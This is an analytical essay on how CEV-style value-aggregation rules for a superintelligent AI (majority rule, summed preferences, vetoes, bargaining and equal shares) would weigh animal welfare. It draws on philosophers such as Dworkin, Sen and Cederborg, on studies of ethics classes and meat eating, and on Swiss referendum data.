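Suppose an investor thinks she could secure a tenth of the future by backing a rival project. Under equal weighting, she would get one part in eight billion. She might still accept if she mainly wants a pleasant life, or if she fears that a race between projects would end in disaster. Otherwise the designers might have to offer her the tenth. But ten such investors would use up the whole future, leaving no share for an eleventh, for people with no power to disrupt the project, or for animals.

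Weighting by present influence also rewards people for gaining the power to cause trouble before the negotiation starts. Equal weighting is harder to exploit this way, and it is simple enough for strangers to check. These advantages support Yudkowsky's choice as a political compromise, but they don't show that animals have a weaker moral claim.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers could count only their allies. Even a simple rule, such as counting everyone alive when the machine starts, could be abused, because one faction could kill its opponents first. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They can't get it from society's combined values, because those values depend on who belongs to society.

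### Filtering out malice

A designer might exclude people who want to harm others, just as some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. Baum considers this for "antisocial psychopaths", but he notes that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed dramatically, so today's definitions could be wrong. Excluding a person would also throw away their harmless wishes.

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, thought that a utilitarian should ignore preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He saw utilitarianism as resting on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. A person with such preferences remains a member of the moral community, and his other preferences still count. The fallback version of CEV follows a similar idea by dropping the parts of people that would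 ignore others if they had unchecked power.

This filter would reverse the result of the earlier example, in which a cruel 1 per cent narrowly outweighed everyone else. The machine would count the victims' loss but not the cruel group's gain, so the cruelty couldn't win however much its supporters enjoyed it.

Malice is hard to identify. Someone who wants the rich to have less may be envious or may believe that large inequalities are unfair. A religious fanatic may feel no hatred for heretics and consider punishing them a painful duty. If the machine deletes only hatred, the fanatic's wish to punish heretics would still count. If it also deletes sincere beliefs about punishment, the designer has taken a position on a moral question that CEV was meant to leave to humanity.

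In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone will enjoy or have, from external preferences, which concern what other people should have. He argued that counting external preferences, even kind ones, could deny people equal treatment.

His example is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes. The pool wins 55 to 45 if everyone votes, but the theatre wins 45 to 40 if only personal preferences count. When the 15 admirers vote, they give the swimmers' interests extra weight, and the theatregoers lose because fewer people approve of their tastes.

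Dworkin didn't think ordinary voting could separate personal preferences from external ones, and he saw individual rights as a protection against the external ones. A machine that could read minds might do better, but some preferences are a mix of both. One of Dworkin's examples is a white student who prefers white classmates. The preference concerns the student's own company, but it depends on a view about other people.

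### Sen's two readers

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that preferences about other people's lives can also make individual freedom conflict with unanimous agreement. In his example, a prude and a man with lewd tastes have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One of them could read it, or no one could.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
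| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the other man. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making the prude read it even more. Sen's proof takes three steps:

1. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude should decide. He chooses nobody.
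2. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man should decide. He chooses to read it.
3. Both men would rather have the prude read it than the lewd man. If the group respects unanimous preferences, it must agree.

Each outcome now loses to another, so the group can't choose any of them without breaking one of its principles. Sen proved that no rule that accepts every possible set of rankings can guarantee two people control over even one private choice each while respecting every unanimous preference.

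This matters for shared allocation, which gives people control over their own shares but also lets them make deals that benefit everyone involved. The two men could agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man won't. Both prefer this to the lewd man reading it, although each gives up control over his own reading. A designer could allow such contracts, but would then have to decide when a person may sign away a protected choice.

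Dworkin's filter removes the conflict by counting only each man's wishes about his own reading. The prude wants to avoid the book and the lewd man wants to read it, so giving it to the lewd man satisfies both wishes. The filter ignores the prude's concern for the other man and the lewd man's delight in embarrassing the prude.

### Cederborg's modified design

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg changes the parliamentary model so that the machine considers a preference about someone in the base only if the preference expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or that person would approve of the machine considering it.

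A friend's wish for Steve to recover from an illness would count even if nobody asked Steve about it. A rival's wish to beat him at chess could count because Steve enjoys the contest. A fanatic's wish to torture Steve wouldn't count, since it shows no concern for him and he wouldn't approve of it.

The filter works before the delegates bargain. The fanatics' delegates no longer try to get the maximum punishment, so the heretics' delegates have no reason to accept a lesser one. The delegates can go on believing in the lottery, because a fanatic who won it could no longer direct the machine to punish anyone.

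Cederborg thinks the original problem arose because Steve lacked influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. If the AI simply does what a group of billions wants, other people decide this for him, however the AI is designed. Cederborg therefore rejects every version of CEV and says that an AI with his filter would no longer be a "Group AI". He considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable design.

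His exception for concern helps with Yudkowsky's case of infants who might never become human adults. The parents' hopes express concern for the infant's wellbeing, so they count even if the infant wouldn't approve. But the prude's wish to protect the lewd man from a book might also count under this exception, and so might the wish of a fanatic who believes that torture will save Steve's soul. Extrapolation could correct the fanatic's factual mistakes, but a dispute over what is good for Steve may remain, and Steve's view wouldn't necessarily settle it.

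The AI must also decide which preferences are about Steve. In Cederborg's original scenario, the AI torments newly created minds that Steve cares about. Someone who wants this done to hurt Steve has a preference about him, and Cederborg argues that any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude that preference. But another person might want to torment new minds for fun, with no thought of Steve. Those minds aren't in the base, so the rule gives them no protection of their own.

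### What filters do for animals

A pig outside the base is in the same position as those created minds. Someone's wish for pigs to suffer isn't about any human in the base, so the machine can count it without anyone's approval.

Cederborg's filter might even protect a person who hurts animals. Suppose Ann wants Steve to stop tormenting his pigs. Her wish is partly about Steve, it doesn't express concern for him, and he wouldn't approve of it. If the machine treats it as a preference about Steve, it ignores her wish but still counts Steve's wish to continue. If Ann only wants the pigs not to suffer, her wish counts, although satisfying it would require the same change in Steve's behaviour. The designer would have to make sure the result didn't depend on how Ann's wish was described.

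Dworkin's broader filter would be worse for animals outside the base. In the earlier example, ten people's wish to protect farm animals outweighs the other ninety's wish for cheap meat by 1,000 points to 180. The filter removes the wish to protect the animals because it is about others, but keeps the wish for cheap meat because it is about the ninety's own dinners. The score is then 180 to 0 against the animals, although nobody in the group wants to hurt them.

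Dworkin's worry about counting some interests twice doesn't apply to a pig outside the base. The swimmers had their own votes before their admirers added more, but the pig has none, so its interests don't count at all if the machine ignores people's concern for it. The filter would do less damage if pigs were in the base, because their own wish not to suffer would still count.

Harsanyi's narrower filter would keep the ten people's goodwill and could remove a sadist's wish to hurt pigs, if the designer counted cruelty to animals as malice. Extending Cederborg's rule to pigs would also exclude the sadist. Neither filter would necessarily remove the ninety people's wish for cheap meat, since they want the meat and don't care whether the pig suffers. The pig would need its own vote or proxy to outweigh that wish, or people in the base willing to spend their influence on it.

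## Would strong preferences against animal welfare survive extrapolation?

Animals would need less protection if extrapolation changed what people wanted. Whether it would change their opposition to animal welfare depends on why they oppose it now. Suppose a machine proposes to close every factory farm, end experiments on animals, and protect wild animals from hunger and predators. Four people object. A shopper wants cheap bacon. A patient wants researchers to keep testing drugs on mice because she puts human health first. A hiker wants wolves to live and hunt as they always have. A sadist likes the thought of animals in pain.

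A pollster might count all four as strong opponents of animal welfare, but only the sadist wants animals to suffer. The others want something else and accept the suffering that comes with it.

### What would change each person's mind?

The shopper is the easiest to satisfy. If a machine could make bacon that tasted the same and cost less, he could have what he wants without changing his view of how much pigs matter. Animals are harder to replace in traditions, because they may be part of the tradition itself. A family might accept a substitute for its Christmas goose, but a bullfighting fan wants a real bull. A farmer who wants to raise cattle as his parents did could at least treat them much better.

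The patient may believe that mice feel very little, or that there is no other way to test a drug. Extrapolation could correct both beliefs if they are wrong. A superintelligence that could predict a drug's effects wouldn't need the mice, so her ranking of humans above animals would no longer hurt them. Human and animal interests could still conflict elsewhere, for example over land. There, learning that pigs feel more than she thought could change her decision if she counts a person's pain as ten times as important as a pig's, but not if she thinks any human interest outweighs any amount of animal pain.

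The hiker may think that wild animals mostly live happy lives, or that trying to help them would damage the ecosystem. More knowledge could change her mind about either. But she may also value wildness for its own sake. In that case she wouldn't want a forest where machines feed the deer and give the wolves artificial meat, even if every animal in it were happier.

Robots that only acted as if they were in pain might satisfy the sadist if he enjoys the spectacle, but not if he wants the pain to be real, since his extrapolated self would know the difference. Someone who wants a wolf to suffer for killing his sheep might relent once he accepted that the wolf couldn't have known better. A person who enjoys an animal's pain for its own sake hasn't made a factual mistake, so extrapolation would change him only if his other desires went against this one, as Fred's did.

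### The case for agreement

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to extrapolate people far enough to find out which ordinary modern practices would one day horrify them, as slavery does now. One of his examples was keeping chimpanzees in cages. His other examples included sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools, so he wasn't predicting that humanity would take the animals' side. Caged chimpanzees are also an easy case, since they resemble humans and few people gain much from the cages, whereas billions of people eat chicken.

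There are still reasons to expect extrapolation to help chickens. Few people have seen the inside of a factory farm, and a superintelligence might be able to work out what a hen there feels. Many people love their dogs but eat pigs and can't justify the difference, so an argument about consistency could persuade them. Some meat-eaters already wish they ate less meat, and CEV is supposed to take account of people's wish to be better.

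People may also underestimate how much others care about animals. *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States*, from Faunalytics, a research organisation that serves animal advocates, describes a survey in which 86 per cent of respondents supported a federal law against cruelty to wild animals. On average, respondents guessed that only 62 per cent of the public would. Someone who keeps quiet about animals for fear of seeming odd might speak up after learning this, and CEV would model how speaking up affected everyone else.

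### The case for lasting disagreement

The same pressures could also lead people to care less about animals. A dog-lover who eats pigs can become consistent by giving up pork or by caring less about dogs.

Philosophers have split in this way over predators. If the suffering of wild animals matters, people apparently ought to stop lions from killing gazelles. Sleegers, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* that some philosophers found this conclusion so absurd that they rejected moral concern for individual wild animals. Others kept the concern and looked for ways to help, including genetically altering predators. Both positions are consistent, so we can't choose between them on consistency alone.

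The order in which a person hears the arguments may also matter. A woman who first learns how a fawn starves may come to see nature as a disaster that people should relieve. If she had first spent years studying how wolves shape a forest, she might have found that concern sentimental. The machine could model her under both orders, but if they led her to different views, her volition would be spread out and the machine would have less reason to act on it.

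Some commitments may survive any amount of argument. A man who believes that God gave humans the animals to use is partly making a factual claim, which more knowledge could confirm or refute. But if he holds the belief mainly out of loyalty to his community, he may keep using animals even after he stops believing it. The hiker may learn how a deer dies and still want wolves. People who care about animals could also remain divided. Sleegers and colleagues point out that an activist concerned with animals' rights may see no violation when a deer starves naturally, while one concerned with suffering may want to feed it.

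Confidence that everyone will eventually agree is poor evidence that they will. Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers would want humanity extrapolated a long way because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam. An activist may be right to expect that everyone would give up meat after enough thought, but the programmers are just as confident in their own prediction.

### What happens when people study the arguments?

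No experiment has measured an extrapolated preference. The available studies show what people say, buy or vote for today, sometimes after a little more thought than usual.

The best evidence on the effect of arguments comes from philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, could watch a campaign video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. Singer, who is famous for arguing for vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected these students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because he had found that ethics professors ate about as much meat as other professors.

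About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also had campus receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

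All the instructors who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and the video might have done most of the work. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore reported a second study, with 730 students. Most of the instructors ate meat, and only about half of the students saw the video. The results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
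| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 37% | 54% |
| Agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate it | 32% | 42% |
| Purchases containing meat, students who saw the video | 30% | 21% |
| Purchases containing meat, students who didn't | 30% | 25% |
| Purchases containing meat, students not in the classes | 31% | 30% |

The video made no detectable difference to students' opinions, so reading and discussion seem to have been enough to change them. The evidence on purchases is weaker, because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes, and the fall among those who hadn't seen the video was barely statistically significant.

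These are large changes for an hour of teaching, but they don't show what students would conclude after longer reflection. The researchers chose the topic partly because they thought students' opinions were unstable. The assigned reading argued for only one side, although the instructors raised objections in class. Almost half of the students still didn't agree that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical.

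The changes may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment with 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College. Half of the classes learned about meat's effects on the climate and on health, and the other half about economic inequality. Among students taught about meat, the share of meals containing it fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports a British experiment that measured only one choice. About 20 per cent of students who had watched a video on the ethics or environmental effects of animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, compared with none of those who had watched an unrelated video. The study had only 102 participants, and the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the ethics and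 environment groups.

People's food purchases can also conflict with their opinions. In the second Riverside study, meat appeared in 20 per cent of later purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical, and in 26 per cent of those by the rest. A machine that learned values from receipts would barely detect this disagreement. CEV would have more reason to give weight to the students' guilt, if that guilt reflects a sincere wish to behave differently.

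Professional philosophers have had much longer to think. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60 per cent of ethics professors thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45 per cent of other philosophy professors and 19.6 per cent of professors in other subjects. This fits the case for agreement, but people who already worry about such questions may be more likely to become ethicists. Some 40 per cent of the ethicists also hadn't reached that conclusion, despite years of reflection.

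### How common and how strong is each attitude?

In September 2022, Swiss voters had to weigh the welfare of farm animals against the price of food when they voted on a proposal to ban factory farming. The proposal would also have set stricter rules for housing, outdoor access, slaughter and group size, according to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*. The same rules would have applied to imported animal products. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt, according to Naoki Peter of the campaign group Sentience Politics.

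The proposal would have amended the constitution, so it needed a majority of both voters and cantons, a rule set out in GS Times' *Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban factory farming*. But 62.9 per cent of voters voted no and only one canton, Basel-Stadt, voted yes, according to the political database Swissvotes.

Few of these voters seem to have resembled the sadist. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022) surveyed 3,112 eligible voters and found that opponents thought Swiss law already protected farm animals well enough and feared that meat would become more expensive. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price crisis* (2022) quotes one opponent who predicted that animal products would cost 20 to 40 per cent more. Cheap substitutes would remove the worry about prices. Learning how Swiss hens feel might change some people's opinion of the law, but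 how much protection animals should have is partly a question of values.

The opposition was broad, but much of it may not have been strong. Voters rated the proposal's importance to them at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for a pension reform on the same ballot. Thirty-one per cent gave it a nine or ten, but that includes supporters. City-dwellers were almost evenly divided, with 52 per cent voting no, compared with 71 per cent in the countryside.

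Swissvotes adds that polls looked favourable little more than a month before the vote. Polls can be wrong, and the people who answer them aren't always the people who vote. But if opinion did shift, it moved against the animals during a campaign in which both sides made their case. The Riverside students moved towards the animals after reading one side. The effect of hearing more arguments may depend heavily on which arguments people hear.

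The patient's view, that human interests come first, seems to be even more common. In February 2022, Swiss voters clearly rejected an unconditional ban on experiments on animals and humans. According to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Februar 2022* (2022), the ban failed to win a majority even among people who strongly trusted animal-protection organisations. The ban would also have covered imported products developed through such experiments, which presumably includes most new medicines. The vote therefore suggests that most people put human health above laboratory animals, but it is little evidence of whether they would put a human's minor convenience above an animal's agony.

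Fewer people seem to want wild nature left strictly alone. Sleegers and colleagues developed a questionnaire about wild animals in a series of studies with 2,866 participants. Many cared about animals' suffering in nature and supported at least some ways of reducing it. Participants were more willing to provide for animals' basic needs or help them in natural disasters than to genetically modify them. The researchers cite an older study in which 83 per cent of respondents found it acceptable to feed starving plant-eaters in winter.

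Campaigners for wild animals often blame public indifference on a rosy view of nature. Sleegers and colleagues found only a weak link between that view and how much people cared. Correcting that view might therefore change fewer minds than campaigners hope, although a correlation can't show what would happen if people learned the truth.

People can want to feed a hungry deer and still want wolves in the forest. Chapron, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth*, surveyed 10,000 people across the European Union. They found strong support for the recovery of wolves, bears and lynx, but most respondents opposed both hunting these animals and letting their numbers grow further. This suggests that many Europeans value having some wild predators, but not that they would insist on them whatever the harm to prey. Few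 people have considered whether they would want a machine to replace wolves that hunt with well-fed ones that don't.

Wanting animals to suffer is probably rare. In the American survey, 14 per cent of respondents didn't support a federal law against cruelty to wild animals, but some of them may have been undecided or disliked federal laws in general. Such surveys can't rule out a small group who intensely want animals to suffer. If one person in 10,000 wanted this, that would be 800,000 people worldwide. A random survey of 1,000 people would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one of them, and that person might not admit it.

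## Could a small group opposed to animal welfare prevail?

If 800,000 people, a ten-thousandth of humanity, intensely wanted animals to suffer, the aggregation rule would largely determine how much they could get. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers the reverse case and argues that a small group could protect animals. He doesn't expect most of humanity to be "deriving huge amounts of utility from hurting animals" once a superintelligence exists, so a small part of the population that strongly opposed hurting them should be decisive.

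A rule that multiplies numbers by strength of preference doesn't favour animals, though. If most people also gain little from protecting them, a small group strongly against protection can be decisive in the same way. Suppose 95 people in a hundred are indifferent to animals. If the other five all support protection or all oppose it, they get their way, however mild their preference.

Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on his premise that few people would gain much from harming animals. The premise is plausible, since a machine that can make perfect artificial bacon removes most people's reason to keep pigs in crates. But it describes most people, and under this rule a few opponents who care a great deal can prevail. If ten defenders face five opponents and everybody else is indifferent, the opponents win once each of them cares more than twice as much as each defender, because the indifferent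 people add no weight to either side.

The premise fails in the "selfish bastards" scenario, where the majority enjoys its power over artificial people too much for the minority to outweigh it. The result would be the same if the victims were pigs instead of artificial people.

### A hundred people

In an invented example for comparing the rules, 85 of a hundred people mildly favour full protection for animals, on farms and in the wild, and value it at 1 point each. Ten care a lot and value it at 20 points each. The remaining five oppose protection and value its absence at k points each. They might be bullfighting fans, or hikers who want wolves to go on hunting, but they don't value animal suffering for its own sake. The points are on a shared scale, and the machine has already extrapolated everyone's wishes.

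Majority rule protects the animals by 95 votes to 5, whatever the value of k. The five have a better chance if people vote on whole futures instead of on this one question. Each of the 85 would lose only a point by accepting a future without protection, so some might vote for one because they preferred its cities or music. The five would need 46 of the 85 for a majority.

If the machine adds up strengths of preference, protection scores 85 × 1 + 10 × 20 = 285 points and its absence scores 5k. The five win if k exceeds 57. The ten committed defenders supply about 70 per cent of the points for protection, so a small group that cares a lot helps the animals, as Yudkowsky expected. If the ten cared no more than the 85, protection would score 95 points and the five would win once k exceeded 19. If the ten kept their strong feelings but the 85 were indifferent, the threshold would be 40.

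Whether k could be that high depends partly on how the machine makes people's scales comparable. Suppose each of the 95 cares equally about M independent yes-or-no questions, including this one, while the five care only about this one. Under range scaling, each of the 95 can put only 1/M of their range behind protection, while each opponent puts their whole range against it, so the five win once M exceeds 19. Under variance scaling, each of the 95 has 1/√M of an opponent's weight on the question, so the five win only once M exceeds 361.

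This reverses the earlier result for Bob, who gained enormous power from variance scaling and none from range scaling. Bob wanted a single future out of an astronomical number, while the five would be content with half of all possible futures, so they are much less unusual by the measure used in variance scaling. If the ten defenders are equally single-minded, the five lose under either method, because ten people put their whole weight on animals and only five put theirs on the other side.

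Yudkowsky's 2004 rule about narrow futures would probably treat some parts of full protection differently from others. Banning bullfights only rules something out, but rebuilding every forest so that no deer ever starves or meets a wolf requires a much more specific future. Five strong objectors might stop that even if k were well below 57. Yudkowsky gave no numbers, so it is impossible to calculate how specific a future would have to be for them to stop it.

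### Vetoes and the price of consent

If each person has a veto and the default is the present world, any one of the five can keep its farms and wolves. If the default already protects animals, any one of the 95 can keep those protections. With the present world as the default, someone who wanted the machine to invent a new way to torment animals would need everyone's consent, whereas the hiker could preserve an existing cruelty with a single veto.

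The five might sell their consent. Suppose one point is worth one unit of resources to everybody, and k is 10. Each of the five would accept protection for at least 10 units, or 50 in total. The other 95 would pay up to 285 units between them, so a deal is possible, and the five could hold out for as much as 57 units each. The ten defenders could pay the 50-unit minimum on their own, giving 5 units each for something they value at 20. But a person who opposes protection on principle may refuse any price, and one refusal would stop the deal.

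A proportional veto removes that power. Under the formula Ianovski and Kondratev use, five people in a hundred can block four outcomes if there are a hundred, and none if there are only two. They can prevent protection altogether only if the list contains four protective futures or fewer. Suppose fifty of the hundred futures are protective. The five can strike out the four they like least, which might be the ones that change wild nature most. The other 95 people can block 94 outcomes, so if they all prefer every protective future to every unprotective one, they can strike out all fifty unprotective futures. The animals are then protected, though perhaps not in the way most people would have chosen. Ianovski and Kondratev prove that a rule that always respects the proportional veto cannot always select an outcome that more than half the voters rank first.

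The mild feelings of the 85 are a weak point here too. If they judge futures mainly by things other than animal welfare, the ten defenders have to act alone. They can veto nine outcomes, which leaves 41 of the 50 unprotective futures.

A vote on the finished result would matter only if one of the small groups controlled it. If the five were the project's only contributors, their combined volition could reject a protective future, then reject the fallback and shut the machine down, which would leave them with the default outcome. Under Arbital's procedure, they should do this only if they find protection too horrible to allow, and it is hard to imagine a bullfighting fan feeling that way about a world without bullfights.

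Delegates who bargain can also offer compensation for consent, but the amount depends on the negotiation baseline. Under a random-dictator baseline, the five start with a 5 per cent chance of getting their way. If they give that up, they each lose 0.05k, or half a unit if k is 10. The others gain 14.25 units in total from removing the risk, so the five could receive at most 2.85 units each. Their loss and maximum compensation are both a twentieth of what they would be with a veto, which would make their preferred outcome certain instead of 5 per cent likely.

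If k exceeds 57, the five would instead compensate the others for giving up protection. The others would lose a 95 per cent chance of something worth 285 points, so they would need at least 270.75 units in return. When the machine simply adds up preferences, the five get the same result without compensating anyone. Bargaining at least makes an intense minority compensate the people it overrides, though the animals receive none of it.

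Deals like this matter in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought on how humanity might reach a very good future. According to the essay, the most likely route is that only some people come to hold the right moral view, or want to promote it, and then trade or compromise with the rest. That would suit ten committed defenders of animal welfare among 85 people who hardly mind either way.

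### When the five want cruelty

Now suppose the five oppose protection and also want animals to suffer. For simplicity, assume each of the other 95 values protection at 1, an unprotected future at 0, and a future full of deliberate cruelty at −s.

Majority rule still protects the animals. Adding up preferences makes it harder than before for the five to prevail, and more so the more their cruelty horrifies other people. Each of the 95 people loses 1 + s points under cruelty compared with protection, so each of the five would have to gain more than 19 × (1 + s) points from it. If s is 100, that is 1,919 points.

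Under a random-dictator baseline, other people's horror strengthens the five. Without a deal, each of the 95 expects

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × s = 0.95 − 0.05s

This falls below zero when s exceeds 19. The 95 would then rather give up protection everywhere than risk going without an agreement. If s is 100, each of them expects −4.05, so they would even accept a milder cruelty that was certain to happen, as long as each of them lost less than about 4 points. The 95 could therefore end up voting for a future in which animals suffer, even though they all want the opposite.

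That is the worst deal the 95 would accept, and they might get a better one. Suppose the five rate an unprotected future halfway between protection and the cruelty they want. Under the Nash solution, which compares each side's gain over the baseline, animals would have about a 15 per cent chance of losing protection when s is 19 and about a 35 per cent chance when s is 100. They would be certain to lose it when s reaches 361.

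*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes how a rule like this can misjudge what people care about. Once the delegates consider an extreme punishment possible, the model treats its victims as almost indifferent between a lesser punishment and the outcome they want, because the difference between those two is tiny compared with the difference between the lesser punishment and the extreme one. Here, if s is a million, the difference between protected animals and factory farms would likewise take up about a millionth of each person's scale, so it would hardly affect the bargaining, however much the 95 wanted to close the farms.

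People who care about animals are therefore open to pressure in a way that indifferent people aren't. Replacing the lottery with certain protection is worth 0.05 × (1 + s) units to someone who cares, or 5.05 units if s is 100. It is worth nothing to someone who is indifferent, so that person has no reason to give up anything for it. With 95 people who care, the five could demand up to about 96 units each. If they had opposed protection without wanting cruelty, they could have demanded at most 0.95 of a unit each. If only ten people cared and the other 85 were indifferent, the five could still demand about 10 units each, and the ten would have to provide the whole amount.

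This weakens Yudkowsky's defence of making people who care about animals use their own influence on animals' behalf. He thought this was fair when the alternative was to impose their wishes on people who don't care. But here they would have to trade their influence for the agreement of cruel people, while the indifferent majority kept its influence for other things. Anyone who stopped caring about animals could keep theirs too.

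Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats might be hard to prevent and could destroy much of the future's value, or even make it worse than nothing. The five aren't making threats in the usual sense, because they sincerely want what they say they want. If the designer counted malice towards animals, a filter that removed malicious wishes before the bargaining would take away their power. It wouldn't affect the bullfighting fans and hikers, who don't want to see animals in pain for its own sake.

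If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the five could not demand anything, and the animals would be as safe as they are under majority rule.

### Five per cent of the future

Equal shares give the five control over 5 per cent of all resources. If no common rules apply, animals in those shares have no protection, while the other 95 people can protect the animals in theirs. Even 5 per cent could contain a great deal. If there were a trillion simulated universes to divide, the low end of Yampolskiy's estimate, the five would control 50 billion.

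A cruel owner could also fit much suffering into a small share. Moret worries that people might create simulations with especially intense suffering for entertainment or to satisfy sadistic wishes. He points out that wild animals and digital minds can go on suffering with little intervention. Humans in the same position would try to take control or stop having children, so their captor would have to keep intervening. Since digital minds may also take few resources to copy, the five's share of resources is a poor guide to the share of minds that would suffer.

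Even if suffering were proportional to resources, other people might regard the division as a disaster. Someone who cares about animals everywhere gets 95 per cent of the value of protection and 5 per cent of the harm of cruelty, which comes to 0.95 − 0.05s, the same as under the random dictator. When s exceeds 19, each of the 95 would prefer a single future with no protection anywhere to separate shares in which the five do as they like. The cruelty in the five shares would also actually happen, unlike the lottery, which the delegates only imagine.

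In the milder case, where the five only oppose protection, a trade could extend protection to their shares if they got something in return. They could also be stopped under ELYSIUM's proposed cancellation rule, which lets anyone surrender resources to destroy an equal amount of someone else's. The 95 could cancel everything the five do by giving up about a nineteenth of a share each. If only the ten defenders cared enough to take part, each would have to give up half a share. Again, the more people care, the more they give up. Cancelling everything would also destroy whatever harmless things the five were doing.

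A common rule against cruelty would avoid these problems, but ELYSIUM's rule that new minds must consent to their creation is poorly suited to animals. A pig can't consent to being created, so the rule, read strictly, would prevent anyone from breeding pigs, including people who wanted to give them excellent lives. If the designer exempted animals, the rule would no longer protect them.

In describing a good society, Yudkowsky preferred a small set of background rules that would work like laws of nature and be simple enough for everyone to learn. One such rule might be that no animal can feel agony. The hundred people would still have to choose this rule together before they separated. A majority vote would adopt it by 95 to 5, but if the decision had to be unanimous, any one of the five could block it.

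### If most people want to use animals

In the examples so far, most people have at least mildly favoured protecting animals. Suppose instead that 90 people mildly favour using animals, at 1 point each, and 10 defend them. This is close to the situation Yudkowsky's claim was about.

Majority rule leaves the animals unprotected by 90 votes to 10. If the machine instead adds up preferences by strength, the ten win when each of them cares more than 9 times as much as each of the ninety. If each of the ten has 20 points at stake and each of the ninety has 1, the ten win by 200 to 90 and the animals are protected. If each of the ninety gained 3 points from using animals, the ten would need more than 27 points each. Yudkowsky's premise therefore matters, because a smaller or less strongly opposed group can protect animals when people gain less from harming them.

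If delegates bargained under a random-dictator baseline, the ten would have to compensate the ninety to get the same result. Each of the ninety would be giving up a 90 per cent chance of something worth 1 point, so they would each want at least 0.9 of a unit. That comes to 81 units, or 8.1 from each of the ten. With 20 points each at stake, each of the ten would gain 18 from the deal, well over the 8.1 they would give up. If the option with the most votes simply wins, the ninety have no reason to make the deal. The same Forethought piece mentions the tyranny of the majority as one thing that could prevent trade, and suggests that a majority might ban the very best things.

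An individual veto again preserves the default. If the default is the present world, the ten could try to win everyone's consent by offering each person at least 9 units. If the default already protected animals, any defender could use a veto to keep that protection without giving anything up.

Under a proportional veto, unlike under majority rule, the ten can block nine outcomes out of a hundred. That isn't enough to stop people from using animals if there are many ways of doing so. But if the ten agree on which futures are worst, they can block the nine cruellest. The ninety, who only mildly prefer using animals, might not much mind losing those.

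If ten people in a hundred wanted to protect animals, equal shares would protect animals in only a tenth of the future. The ten could then extend protection gradually by paying individual owners. If each of the other ninety would accept 1 unit to stop using animals, ten units would protect animals in ten more shares. Unlike an individual veto, this arrangement doesn't let one owner who refuses payment prevent protection everywhere else.

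### The rules side by side

The table summarizes the results. In the left-hand case, 85 people value protection at 1 and ten value it at 20. In the middle case, all 95 value it at 1. In the right-hand case, the ninety people each value using animals at 1.

| Rule | 5 oppose protection, 95 want it | 5 want animals to suffer, 95 want protection | 90 want to use animals, 10 defend them |
|---|---|---|---|
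| Majority rule | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| Adding up strengths | Protected unless k exceeds 57 | Protected unless each of the five gains more than 19 × (1 + s) | Protected if each defender values it above 9 |
| A veto for each person | Default stays unless everyone accepts a deal | Default stays unless everyone accepts a deal | Default stays unless everyone accepts a deal |
| Proportional veto, 100 outcomes | The five block 4 | The five block 4 | The ten block 9 |
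| Bargaining, most votes win | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| Bargaining, random-dictator baseline | Protected for a payment if k is below 57 | The 95 would give up all protection if s exceeds 19 | Protected for a payment if each defender values it above 9 |
| Equal shares, no common rules | 5% of resources unprotected | 5% of resources open to cruelty | 90% of resources unprotected |

The thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If the left-hand case had ten opponents instead of five, and 80 mild supporters instead of 85, protection would score 280 points and the opponents would win with more than 28 points each. The proportional veto also depends on how the designer divides up the possible futures, so "4" and "9" are little guide to what a real machine would choose.

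Other results follow from the rules themselves. k and s make no difference under majority rule. Adding up preferences gives a wish to protect animals the same weight as an equally strong wish to use or hurt them. An individual veto always favours those who like the default, and separate shares always leave some animals exposed if at least one owner wants to harm them and no common rule forbids it.

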